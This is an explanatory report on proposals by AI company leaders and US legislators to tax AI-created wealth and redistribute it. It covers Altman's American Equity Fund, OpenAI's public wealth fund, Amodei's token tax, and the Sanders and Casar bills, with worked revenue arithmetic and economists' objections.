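# AI lab leaders' proposals to tax AI wealth and redistribute it

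## How governments depend on taxing wages, and what AI could change

Since 2021, the heads of two American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have proposed that governments tax the wealth AI creates, including that of their own companies, and share it with the public. Their proposed taxes range from a yearly charge on the value of large companies to a levy on each sale of AI output. All of them respond to the worry that if AI does work people are now paid to do, income that used to go to workers as wages will go to company owners as profit. This would hurt workers first, but it would also hurt governments, because they raise so much of their money by taxing wages.

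### Where federal revenue comes from

The US federal government collected $5.403 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. According to Treasury figures compiled by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, the individual income tax brought in $2,846 billion (52.7%), and social insurance taxes, which are mostly payroll taxes, brought in $1,812 billion (33.5%). The corporation tax brought in $381 billion (7.1%), and customs duties and everything else made up the remaining 6.7%. With spending at about $7.4 trillion, the government had no surplus to absorb a loss of revenue and borrowed $1.99 trillion, the largest shortfall in five years according to *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026).

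Wage taxes, meaning payroll taxes plus the income tax on wages, supply between 33.5% and 86.2% of federal receipts. The lower figure assumes that none of the income tax falls on wages, and the higher figure assumes that all of it does. The range is wide because the Treasury's headline figures don't separate the income tax on wages from the tax on dividends, interest, rent, capital gains and the profits of unincorporated businesses. Wages are by far the largest kind of income on American tax returns, so the true share is well above 33.5%.

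Worker and employer each pay payroll taxes of 6.2% of the wage to Social Security, up to a yearly cap on earnings, and 1.45% to Medicare, with no cap. High earners pay Medicare a further 0.9%. The Social Security cap is $184,500 in 2026 and rises to $192,300 in 2027 (Bell, 2026, *Taxable Social Security wage base in 2027 will be $192,300*). The money goes into separate trust funds for retirement and survivors' pensions, for disability benefits, and for the part of Medicare that covers hospital stays. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) puts payroll taxes at 91% of the retirement fund's income in 2025, 96% of the disability fund's and 87% of the hospital fund's. Medicare's cover for doctors and prescription drugs draws on general revenue and patients' premiums. A smaller payroll tax helps fund unemployment insurance.

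The earmarking matters because once a trust fund has used up its reserves, it can pay out only what comes in. A fall in taxable wages would then cut benefits unless Congress stepped in. The retirement fund spent $200 billion more than it received in 2025, and the Social Security and Medicare Trustees expect its reserves to run out in the last quarter of 2032, after which its income would cover 78% of scheduled benefits. They attribute this year's worsening of Social Security's long-term outlook to lower birth rates, lower immigration and the tax law of July 2025, and do not list AI as a cause.

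Other rich countries also depend on taxing wages, though not always so heavily. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance (the British payroll tax) together raise roughly two-fifths of public revenue, and value-added tax, charged at 20% on most sales, raises about another sixth. The comparison with the US is loose, because the British total includes local taxes and the American one does not. Still, the US federal government has no general sales tax, which matters because a sales tax collects the same amount from a shopper whose money came from dividends as from one whose money came from a salary. If income shifted from wages to capital, a sales tax would lose revenue only to the extent that owners of capital spend less of their income than workers do.

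The corporate income tax is the American tax that should capture income as it moves from wages to profits, but its share of federal revenue has been falling for decades. *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, puts that share at 20–25% in the 1950s and 1960s and about 9% in fiscal 2025. The Center, a left-leaning research group in Washington, attributes the decline partly to the growth of businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' personal returns, faster write-offs for equipment, companies shifting profits to low-tax countries, and the 2017 law that cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%.

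### What happens to $100 that moves from a payroll to profit

Suppose a company spends $100 on a worker's labour, of which $92.89 is the wage and $7.11 is the employer's payroll tax. The worker earns less than the Social Security cap and pays income tax at a middling rate of 22% on the last dollars earned. Software then takes over the work. For simplicity, suppose the software costs nothing, so the whole $100 becomes profit. The table shows the federal tax on that $100 before and after the change. The "after" figures cover two cases: the company pays out all of the after-tax profit as a dividend to a shareholder who owes the usual 15%, or it keeps the profit.

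| Federal tax | $100 spent on a worker | $100 of profit, paid out as a dividend | $100 of profit, kept in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax, both halves (15.3% of the wage) | $14.21 | – | – |
| Income tax on the wage (22%) | $20.44 | – | – |
| Corporation tax (21%) | – | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Shareholder's tax on the remaining $79 (15%) | – | $11.85 | $0 for now |
| **Total** | **$34.65** | **$32.85** | **$21.00** |

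The employer's half of the payroll tax fairly counts as a tax on labour, because research cited by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities finds that employers pass it on to workers as lower wages.

The size of the loss depends heavily on what happens to the profit. If the company pays it all out to a taxable shareholder, the government loses less than $2 and can even come out ahead. A very rich shareholder owes 23.8% on dividends, which would raise the total tax to $39.80, and the government collects only $25.36 in the first place from a lower-paid worker in the 12% income-tax band. If the company keeps the money, the government loses much more, $13.65 out of every $100. The loss is similar when the dividend goes to a retirement account, a charity or a foreign investor. These shareholders hold much of the stock of American companies and pay little or no US tax on dividends when they receive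 them.

Two of the simplifications make the government's position look better than it is. First, few companies pay the full 21%, because of the write-offs and profit-shifting mentioned earlier. Second, the example treats AI as free, but a company that replaces a worker will pay part of the $100 to an AI supplier. That supplier owes corporation tax only if it makes a profit. If it spends everything it earns on chips and electricity, it owes none, though its own suppliers may. One attraction of a token tax is that it applies to sales of AI output whether or not the seller makes a profit.

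The worker's salary also affects which part of the government loses revenue. A single worker earning $250,000 is over the Social Security cap and in the 32% income-tax band. The last $100 spent on this worker yields about $35 in federal tax, almost the same as before, but Social Security gets none of it and Medicare gets less than $4. The general budget therefore takes the loss if AI mainly replaces the top part of high salaries, while the Social Security and Medicare funds take a large part of it if AI replaces ordinary clerical jobs.

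### Why tax on capital gains comes late or never

A company that keeps $79 is worth roughly $79 more, and its shares should rise to match. The last column of the table is still zero because, under American law, a shareholder owes no income tax on that rise until selling the shares. An owner who never needs to sell can put the tax off for life, and can borrow against the shares to pay for living expenses without owing income tax, because a loan does not count as income.

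When an owner dies, heirs are treated as if they had bought the shares at that day's market price, so they never owe capital gains tax on the growth during the owner's lifetime. A separate estate tax exists, but it exempts about the first $30 million of a married couple's wealth, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that only about one estate in 1,000 owes any.

Even when capital gains are eventually taxed, the delay is a problem. Social Security pays pensions every month, and payroll tax reaches the Treasury with almost every paycheck. Capital gains tax collected in 2050 does not help pay pensions in 2033. Altman's 2021 plan, the American Equity Fund, would avoid this delay by taxing the value of companies each year, whether or not anyone sells shares.

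In the economic policy framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) argues that effective tax rates on labour are substantially higher than those on capital, so a shift of income from labour to capital leaves the tax system with "a shrinking share of a growing economy" just as the cost of supporting people out of work rises. The argument depends on effective rates, because the statutory rates on wages and dividends in the table are nearly equal. The gap comes from deferral, exemption and write-offs, so Congress could narrow it by changing those rules, without creating a tax on AI.

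### Where the labour share stands

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, with the rest going to the owners of capital. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is about $330 billion a year. A second official measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, also shows the share falling. Its figure is higher because it compares pay with the output of businesses only and counts part of self-employed income as pay.

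These numbers don't establish that AI has begun to reduce workers' share of GDP, which was falling long before ChatGPT was released. In *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, Sunil (2026) names globalisation and weaker trade unions among the causes, along with automation, which covers decades of industrial machinery and ordinary software. Anthropic, which has no obvious reason to play down its own technology, describes AI's adoption as still early. The labour-market evidence it cites is limited to weaker employment growth in recent years among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI could be the cause, but the effect could still be far too small to change pay across the whole country.

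A falling labour share does not mean falling pay, as International Business Times also points out. If the economy grows by 10% while the labour share drops from 50% to 48%, total pay still rises by 5.6%, and tax on wages rises with it. Something like this seems to be happening now. Federal receipts reached a record in fiscal 2026, up 3% on the year before, even as the labour share reached its low. Spending rose by 6%, so the deficit still grew. The case for new taxes therefore depends on how much AI changes the economy in future. The present tax system could handle the mildest outcome in the economists' models that Anthropic cites, a modest rise in productivity, but not the most extreme, in which output doubles while wages collapse.

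### Funding budgets and replacing pay

A new tax on AI wealth might serve two different purposes, which the proposals often merge. It might fund existing government spending, such as pensions, hospitals, defence and debt interest, as revenue from taxes on wages falls. Or it might give households an income to replace lost pay.

In the $100 example, when the company keeps the profit, the Treasury loses $13.65 and the worker loses $65.35 in take-home pay, nearly five times as much. A tax that replaced only the Treasury's loss would keep Social Security running but wouldn't help the worker pay rent. To replace both losses, the government would have to take $79, which is all the company has left after corporation tax. The actual losses should be smaller, because many displaced workers find other jobs and because AI that raises output creates new income to tax, while the example only shifts existing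 income. But a dollar sent to citizens as a dividend can't also go to the hospital fund, so an estimate of what a tax would raise means little until someone decides whether the money will replace lost tax revenue or workers' lost pay.

Anthropic lists possible sources of revenue separately from ways to redistribute money. The first list includes higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, and the second includes universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) and publicly owned funds. Anthropic does not match particular revenue sources to particular ways of redistributing money, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for an economy in which work no longer supports most people. OpenAI's paper of April 2026 also covers both kinds of measure, according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. It suggests shifting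 taxation from labour towards capital, possibly with taxes related to automated labour, and proposes a fund to give every citizen a stake in AI's growth.

### The proposals by date

Altman proposed the American Equity Fund in March 2021. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a token tax, and that same year Anthropic began a research programme on economic policy. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund. Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, calling for the government to open investment accounts for all Americans and listing taxes that might one day be necessary.

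## Giving citizens shares: Altman's American Equity Fund and OpenAI's public wealth fund

Altman proposed the American Equity Fund in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) expected AI to lower the cost of housing, education and food in a similar way, because labour makes up much of their cost. He expected the same change to shift power from workers to owners. He therefore wanted to tax companies and land, the two assets he thought would hold most of the new wealth, and make every citizen a part-owner.

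### What the 2021 plan would tax

Every company above a certain market value, which Altman did not specify, would owe the fund 2.5% of its own market value each year. It would pay by issuing new shares, which requires no cash but slightly reduces each existing share's claim on the business. Owners of private land would owe 2.5% of its value, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment, partly in dollars and partly in shares, and could spend it on anything. Nobody could sell or borrow against future payments, because people who traded them for a lump sum would again have no stake.

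Altman preferred to tax share value because profits "can be disguised or deferred or offshored". If the company in the earlier $100 example kept its $79 of profit, the American Equity Fund would collect about $2 a year on the resulting rise in market value, for as long as that rise lasted. Altman also had a political reason: he hoped that shared ownership would make citizens want the whole economy to grow, just as people who own a piece of Amazon want its share price to rise. He conceded that this could go too far, and relied on "strong leadership from our government" to balance share prices against the environment and human rights.

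The essay deals briefly with tax avoidance. A private company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue could let its tax build up for a limited number of years until it went public, and one that stayed private for long would pay in cash. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if it earned enough of its revenue in America. Altman thought the larger problem, for which he offered no remedy, was that companies would pay money out instead of investing it. A company that pays its shareholders $10 billion is worth $10 billion less, and so owes $250 million less each year.

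### How Altman reached $13,500

Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. His assumptions give the following sums.

| Step | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Value after doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Value after a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
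| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.13 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash | $13,600 |

Half of the payment depends on asset values doubling. Without that growth it would be $6,800.

The 15% fall looks too small. Suppose a plot of land brings in $5 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return. They will pay $100 for it. If the owner must also pay 2.5% of the price in tax every year, the same $5 has to cover both the return and the tax, so buyers will pay less:

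price = yearly income / (yield + tax rate) = $5 / (0.05 + 0.025) = $66.67

A lasting tax therefore cuts the price by a third. The same formula works for shares, because issuing new ones each year shrinks each holder's claim on the company's payouts. With prices down by a third, Altman's tax would raise $2.67 trillion, enough to pay each adult about $10,700. If assets yielded 3%, prices would fall by 45% and the payment would be about $8,700. Fast-growing companies tend to have low yields, since their owners are paying for profits far in the future, so the shares of AI companies would probably fall by more than the average. The price of an asset yielding 5% might reasonably fall by only 15% if investors expected Congress to repeal the tax after about eight years.

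The missing third of the price is the present value of owners' future tax payments, so citizens gain what owners lose. But the tax is heavy, because 2.5% of land worth $66.67 is $1.67, or 33% of the $5 rent. Companies would owe the tax on top of corporation tax.

The full rate might also not apply within the decade. To ease the transition, Altman proposed that it take effect only once GDP had grown by 50% from the date of the law. The last 50% rise had taken 13 years, though he expected AI to make growth much faster. He gave no schedule for the rates in the meantime. If GDP continued to grow at its earlier pace and the rates rose in proportion to that growth, they would reach about 1.8% after ten years. If asset prices were also down by a third, each adult would then receive about $7,800.

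The thirteen-year figure matches American GDP growth only without an adjustment for inflation, so rising prices would help to trigger the full tax. GDP has grown by about half, from about $22 trillion when Altman wrote to about $33 trillion now. If Congress had passed the plan in March 2021, the tax would already be at or near its full rate, regardless of how much AI had contributed to that growth.

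### The exchange with William Gale

Altman defended the plan in 2022 at a seminar with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, hosted by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In GovAI's transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale likes the idea of making everybody an owner and agrees that a higher income tax would fall mostly on labour, but he worries about how the government would run a wealth tax. If it taxes companies and land, he says, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxes those too, someone has to value them every year, although many rarely change hands. He suggests a consumption tax instead, citing his own research finding that a value-added tax combined with a universal basic income can be more progressive than the income tax.

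Altman agreed that a wealth tax on people would be too difficult, but replied that companies have a share price. He was not worried about yachts because they do not compound in value. Altman did not mention that the company owes the tax whoever owns it, so a shareholder who sells their shares and buys gold does not reduce it. Gale's point about avoidance is therefore stronger against a tax on people's total wealth than against this one.

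The reply about share prices works only for listed companies, because land and private companies have no daily price. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in spring 2026, reported by CFO Dive, came from a private funding round.

An audience member asked how the test for offshore companies would work. Altman said companies already report their revenue by region. He hoped every country would one day charge the same rate, but admitted this was "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the international problems could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Altman asked the seminar to take his forecasts about technology seriously, but said "my economic and policy predictions are probably bad".

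The two men also discussed why the government should give citizens shares rather than cash. Gale expected little difference in the short run, though he thought people were more likely to save shares. Altman thought the difference mattered a great deal. He said that if Amazon's shares rose by 25%, someone who had received $3,000 in cash would resent the company's founder, while someone who had received a share would be delighted. He has kept to this view, and Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* quotes his wish for "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

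On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested a variant in which everyone would receive a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. He had told the GovAI seminar that the cost of intelligence would halve about every two years. If so, people who had to sell their slices to pay rent would get less and less for them.

### OpenAI's paper of April 2026

In its 13-page paper of April 2026, OpenAI kept the idea of giving every citizen a stake but dropped the tax that was to pay for it. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes passages describing a fund that could invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Spreading the money this way would protect the public if today's leading labs lost out to competitors. OpenAI wrote that governments and AI companies should "work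 together to determine how to best seed the Fund". It named no tax rate or fund size, so nobody can calculate what the fund would pay.

OpenAI discussed taxes separately, as a way to protect existing programmes. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* reports that the company warned AI could erode the tax base for Social Security, Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), food aid and housing assistance. OpenAI suggested higher taxes on "capital gains at the top" and on corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and taxes related to automated labour (Fortune, 2026).

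This list differs from the 2021 plan in ways that matter for revenue. It leaves out land and includes corporate income, which Altman had rejected as a tax base because he thought profits were too easy to hide. Revenue from a higher capital gains tax would still arrive late or never unless Congress also changed the rules on unsold shares and inheritance. To tax "AI-driven returns", the government would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from AI.

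Gale's 2022 objection to Bill Gates's proposed robot tax also applies to the tax on automated labour. Gale called the robot tax "a really bad idea" because he could not tell what counted as a robot, since washing machines and Microsoft Windows both save labour. He also pointed out that most American policy subsidises investment, so a tax on labour-saving equipment would work against that policy.

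Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, found the paper more visionary than anything American politicians had produced, but warned readers to suspect self-interest in whatever large technology companies propose. He also noted the gap in the funding and suggested filling it with Altman's earlier 2.5% tax. OpenAI presents the vagueness as deliberate. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them. By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses. Vagueness is defensible in a discussion paper, but Altman had also called his 2021 plan a conversation starter, and that plan specified tax rates, a tax base and a payment that others could check.

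### Talks on a 5% stake

In June 2026, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that Altman had also privately discussed government ownership of AI shares with senior officials, periodically since the start of President Trump's second term. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Quartz (2026) described a wider plan in which Anthropic, Google and Meta would each contribute 5% as well. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which turns the state's oil revenue into dividends for its residents.

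The conversations were "very preliminary", according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal might need an act of Congress. The other companies had not agreed to take part. A source in The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026) denied that Anthropic had discussed a government stake with the administration. It is unclear whether the talks went further after July.

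The administration had not settled where any shares would go. Semafor reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. According to The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025), Trump Accounts may hold only broad funds that track the US stock market. Bessent's plan would therefore require the government to sell the AI shares first or Congress to change the law.

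A single gift of 5% is small compared with the 2021 plan, which would have taken about as much from every large company in two years and continued after that. At OpenAI's spring valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $43 billion. If a fund holding that stake paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would receive roughly $6 a year.

### Sanders's compulsory 50%

Two weeks before news of the 5% offer, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to tax AI companies in shares. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of the shares in companies with at least $200 million in annual AI-related sales. Existing companies would pay 90 days after the law passed, and new ones when they grew large enough. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them so that the public received shares only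 in the AI part.

The bill is stricter about tax avoidance than Altman's essay. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchases to the tax authorities, who could then identify sellers that had failed to pay.

Sanders also wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Altman's plan would instead distribute shares among 250 million adults, who would be unlikely to vote together.

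Bernie Sanders's Senate office values his proposed fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A yearly payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. The $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, which would probably fall if investors feared a second levy or disliked the commission's decisions.

| Proposal | Who gives up shares | How much | Yearly payment |
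|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | All large companies; landowners pay cash | 2.5% every year | $13,600 per adult after ten years on Altman's assumptions; $10,700 if prices fall by a third |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund (April 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | Companies with $200 million or more in AI sales | 50%, once | Just over $1,000 per person |
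| The 5% plan (July 2026) | The largest AI companies | 5%, once | About $100 per person, if it covered every company in Sanders's estimate |

Bernie Sanders's Senate office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would own half of each company, so if share prices halved, the payments would halve too. Alaska's dividend, which Sanders cites as a model, has varied widely. According to the bill's text, it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

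### Objections to public stakes

A fund that owns shares in AI companies may have little cash to pay out. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from these companies "for a very long time", because they spend what they earn. The fund would then have to sell shares to pay citizens. Selling 5% a year would halve its holdings in about 14 years, and the payments would stay level only if share prices rose by about 5% a year. Altman's 2021 fund would not shrink this way, because companies would pay into it every year.

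Other critics expect the public to end up rescuing the companies. Fortune (2026) called a stake in businesses that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism would be fair if the government bought the shares, but a gift of existing shares puts no public money into the company. The Decoder argues more carefully that a government that already owns part of OpenAI would be more likely to save it later. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, though a later Congress could still bail them out with other money.

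Critics also question the motives behind the proposals and their scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* interprets OpenAI's 5% proposal as a hedge against Sanders's 50%. Prospect suggests that a fund might be a way to fend off regulation, and doubts that it could compensate workers, who earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Even the $350 billion from Sanders's fund is about 3% of that. OpenAI declined to comment on the July report, so it has not answered these points directly.

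The stake would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it oversees. As Axios noted, officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would be acting as part-owners of OpenAI. News of the talks came in July, days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman's 2021 plan would extend the same conflict of interest to all voters, since every adult would receive shares whose price might fall when the government regulated AI.

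## Taxing AI companies: Amodei's proposals and the labs' economic programmes

Amodei's most specific idea is to tax AI companies' sales, whereas Altman's 2021 plan would tax companies' value. Since May 2025, Amodei has raised this idea and vaguer alternatives a few sentences at a time, usually as part of a longer warning about jobs.

### What Amodei has proposed

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He expected the response to include taxes on "people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". He suggested a token tax, under which the government would take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn from the use of their models. The money would be "redistributed in some way", but he did not name a programme.

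Axios added that such a tax could raise trillions of dollars. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI companies had annual sales of about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy.

Amodei was more tentative that September. He told a Washington audience that the government would probably have to provide for people during the transition, and that "maybe you might want to tax the AI companies", according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025).

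By January 2026, Amodei had moved from proposing a levy on sales to proposing taxation more generally. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* calls progressive taxation the natural response to a large economy with high inequality, and says the tax could be general or aimed at AI companies. A progressive tax takes a larger share from richer people, which a flat 3% levy on sales does not do, because AI companies would probably pass some of it on to every customer in higher prices. The essay also supports taxing the rich because a few people with fortunes in the trillions could control government policy. But Amodei counts "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the public's misdirected responses to AI. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

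In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei connects a tax to a use for the first time. He writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could help fund a universal basic income. He does not say which companies are relevant, so the term could mean the handful that build the most advanced models or every business that makes money by using them.

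Amodei has consistently held that the government must act, that AI companies should be among those who pay, and that the money should support people who lose work. He has not repeated the 3% rate in either essay or given another, and he has not said how much people should receive. He focuses on lost pay and does not discuss replacing the wage taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare.

### How a government would collect a token tax

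AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Casar (2026) points out in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. The tax could therefore work like an excise duty on petrol. The seller would add up its sales, pay the government, and pass on what it could to customers, who would not have to file anything.

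The government could charge either a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the price. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the recent fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year, which makes a fixed sum hard to sustain. If a million tokens cost $10 and carried a $1 tax, a drop in price to 10 cents would leave the tax at ten times the price. A percentage tax would fall with the price, and it can also cover customers who pay a flat monthly subscription. Amodei's 3% is a percentage, but it would miss a company that runs its own model for its own work, because no sale takes place.

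A compute tax can apply to the stock of hardware, meaning the chips and data centres a company owns, or to the flow of its use, a distinction Albrecht draws in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Either kind can apply while a company is still training a model that has earned nothing, whereas a token tax applies only once there is a sale.

Electricity is one rough measure of AI use. It is easy to meter, but data centres also use it to stream films and store email. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year.

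### Korinek and Lockwood's case for changing the tax over time

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) summarises an argument by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, that the better tax depends on who consumes what the economy produces. As long as people remain the main consumers, a tax on tokens sold to end users works like a narrow sales tax and can raise money even if few people earn wages.

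Taxing consumption stops working well if AI systems become major users of resources. Suppose that people consume $80 of every $100 the economy produces, and the other $20 goes into investment. A 10% tax on consumption raises $8. If AI systems then direct most output into chips, power stations and data centres, leaving people to consume $30 of every $100, the same tax raises $3. Revenue might still grow in dollars if the economy grew fast enough, but the government would collect a much smaller share of output. A tax on computing hardware would reach the output that people no longer consume.

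Korinek and Lockwood accept that this tax would distort investment and oppose it for now. They would turn to it only if wages and human consumption had both become too small a part of the economy to tax. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes their comparison of the tax with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though his Brookings article with Lockwood includes a note that Anthropic had no input into their analysis.

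Korinek and Lockwood's token tax is also narrower than Amodei's. It would fall on final users and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. If an accounting firm paid tax on the AI it used for an audit, the cost would pass into the audit fee and then into the prices its client charges, and the firm would have a reason to use less AI even where AI does the job better. Amodei's 3% tax would apply to both the accounting firm and a person using a chatbot at home.

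### Casar's token tax bill

On 6 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most detailed token tax so far, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which went to two House committees. A company would pay the larger of two amounts. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation tracker's summary of the bill, gives the starting rates as 2% of the market value of the tokens a company processes, or 3% of what it receives for AI services, including some dealings with related companies.

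If a company sells all its tokens at the market price, the two values are the same and the 3% rate applies. The token calculation produces a larger bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A company that processed $200 million worth of tokens but took in $100 million would owe $4 million instead of $3 million. This would catch a company that sold AI cheaply as part of another product. Casar said in a *NY Times* interview, excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that a second measure stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

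It is less clear whether the tax would cover in-house use. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes the first measure as the value of tokens that companies sell, while PRIA describes it as the value of tokens they process. Only PRIA's version would cover a technology company that replaced its own staff with its own model. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no seller to tax. Casar's office says the business running the model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to determine why a company had cut its payroll.

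Both rates start low and rise with unemployment. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. The starting rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5%.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, charities and others to hire people for full-time work in fields such as childcare, housing and infrastructure, with health cover and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Casar told his interviewer that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic", so he would spend the money differently from Amodei. Part of the money would reach Social Security and Medicare indirectly, through the payroll tax that the new employees and their employers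 would pay.

The bill's starting rate on revenue is 3%, as Amodei suggested. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed AI taxes, and neither replied (*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The sponsors are all Democrats, and Thomson Reuters reported in September that Republicans were hesitant about taxing AI. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Casar would then have to reintroduce it.

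### Objections to taxing AI directly

A tax on tokens raises a problem of definition similar to Gale's complaint about robot taxes, that a washing machine might count as a robot. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify one token. Different companies divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a fixed charge per token would favour whoever used the fewest. A tax on revenue would avoid counting tokens, but a company that sells word-processing software with a built-in AI assistant for one monthly fee would have to decide how much of the fee is for AI. Tax authorities already divide up bundled prices for other purposes, so this seems awkward but workable.

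Economists object more strongly to the effect on investment. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel expect an AI tax to slow adoption without necessarily raising enough to address the country's debt, according to Leddy. They would prefer to change how the country taxes capital in general. In their own article, *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, they complain that politicians have been choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax is for.

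Casar replies that slower adoption by big companies is "a feature as much as a bug", because it delays layoffs and gives workers time to adapt. He also argues that the present system favours automation, since employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on software. He and his critics agree that the tax would slow adoption, but disagree about whether that is desirable. Korinek and Lockwood's argument implies an exemption for business use, which would defeat Casar's purpose.

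At 3%, the tax would hardly damage productivity or deter companies from automating jobs. If a company can replace $100 of labour with $20 of AI, the tax adds at most 60 cents, so the company saves at least $79.40 instead of $80. The argument matters more at the higher rates that Casar's bill would impose if unemployment rose, and for uses of AI that are only slightly cheaper than a person.

The tax could burden AI companies more than it burdens their customers. A company with $100 in sales and $2 in profit would owe $3, or 150% of its profit, if it could not raise its prices. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes this point against Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre revenue. Casar sees an advantage in taxing sales regardless of profit, because employers may dismiss workers years before AI companies become profitable, and the tax would already be raising money.

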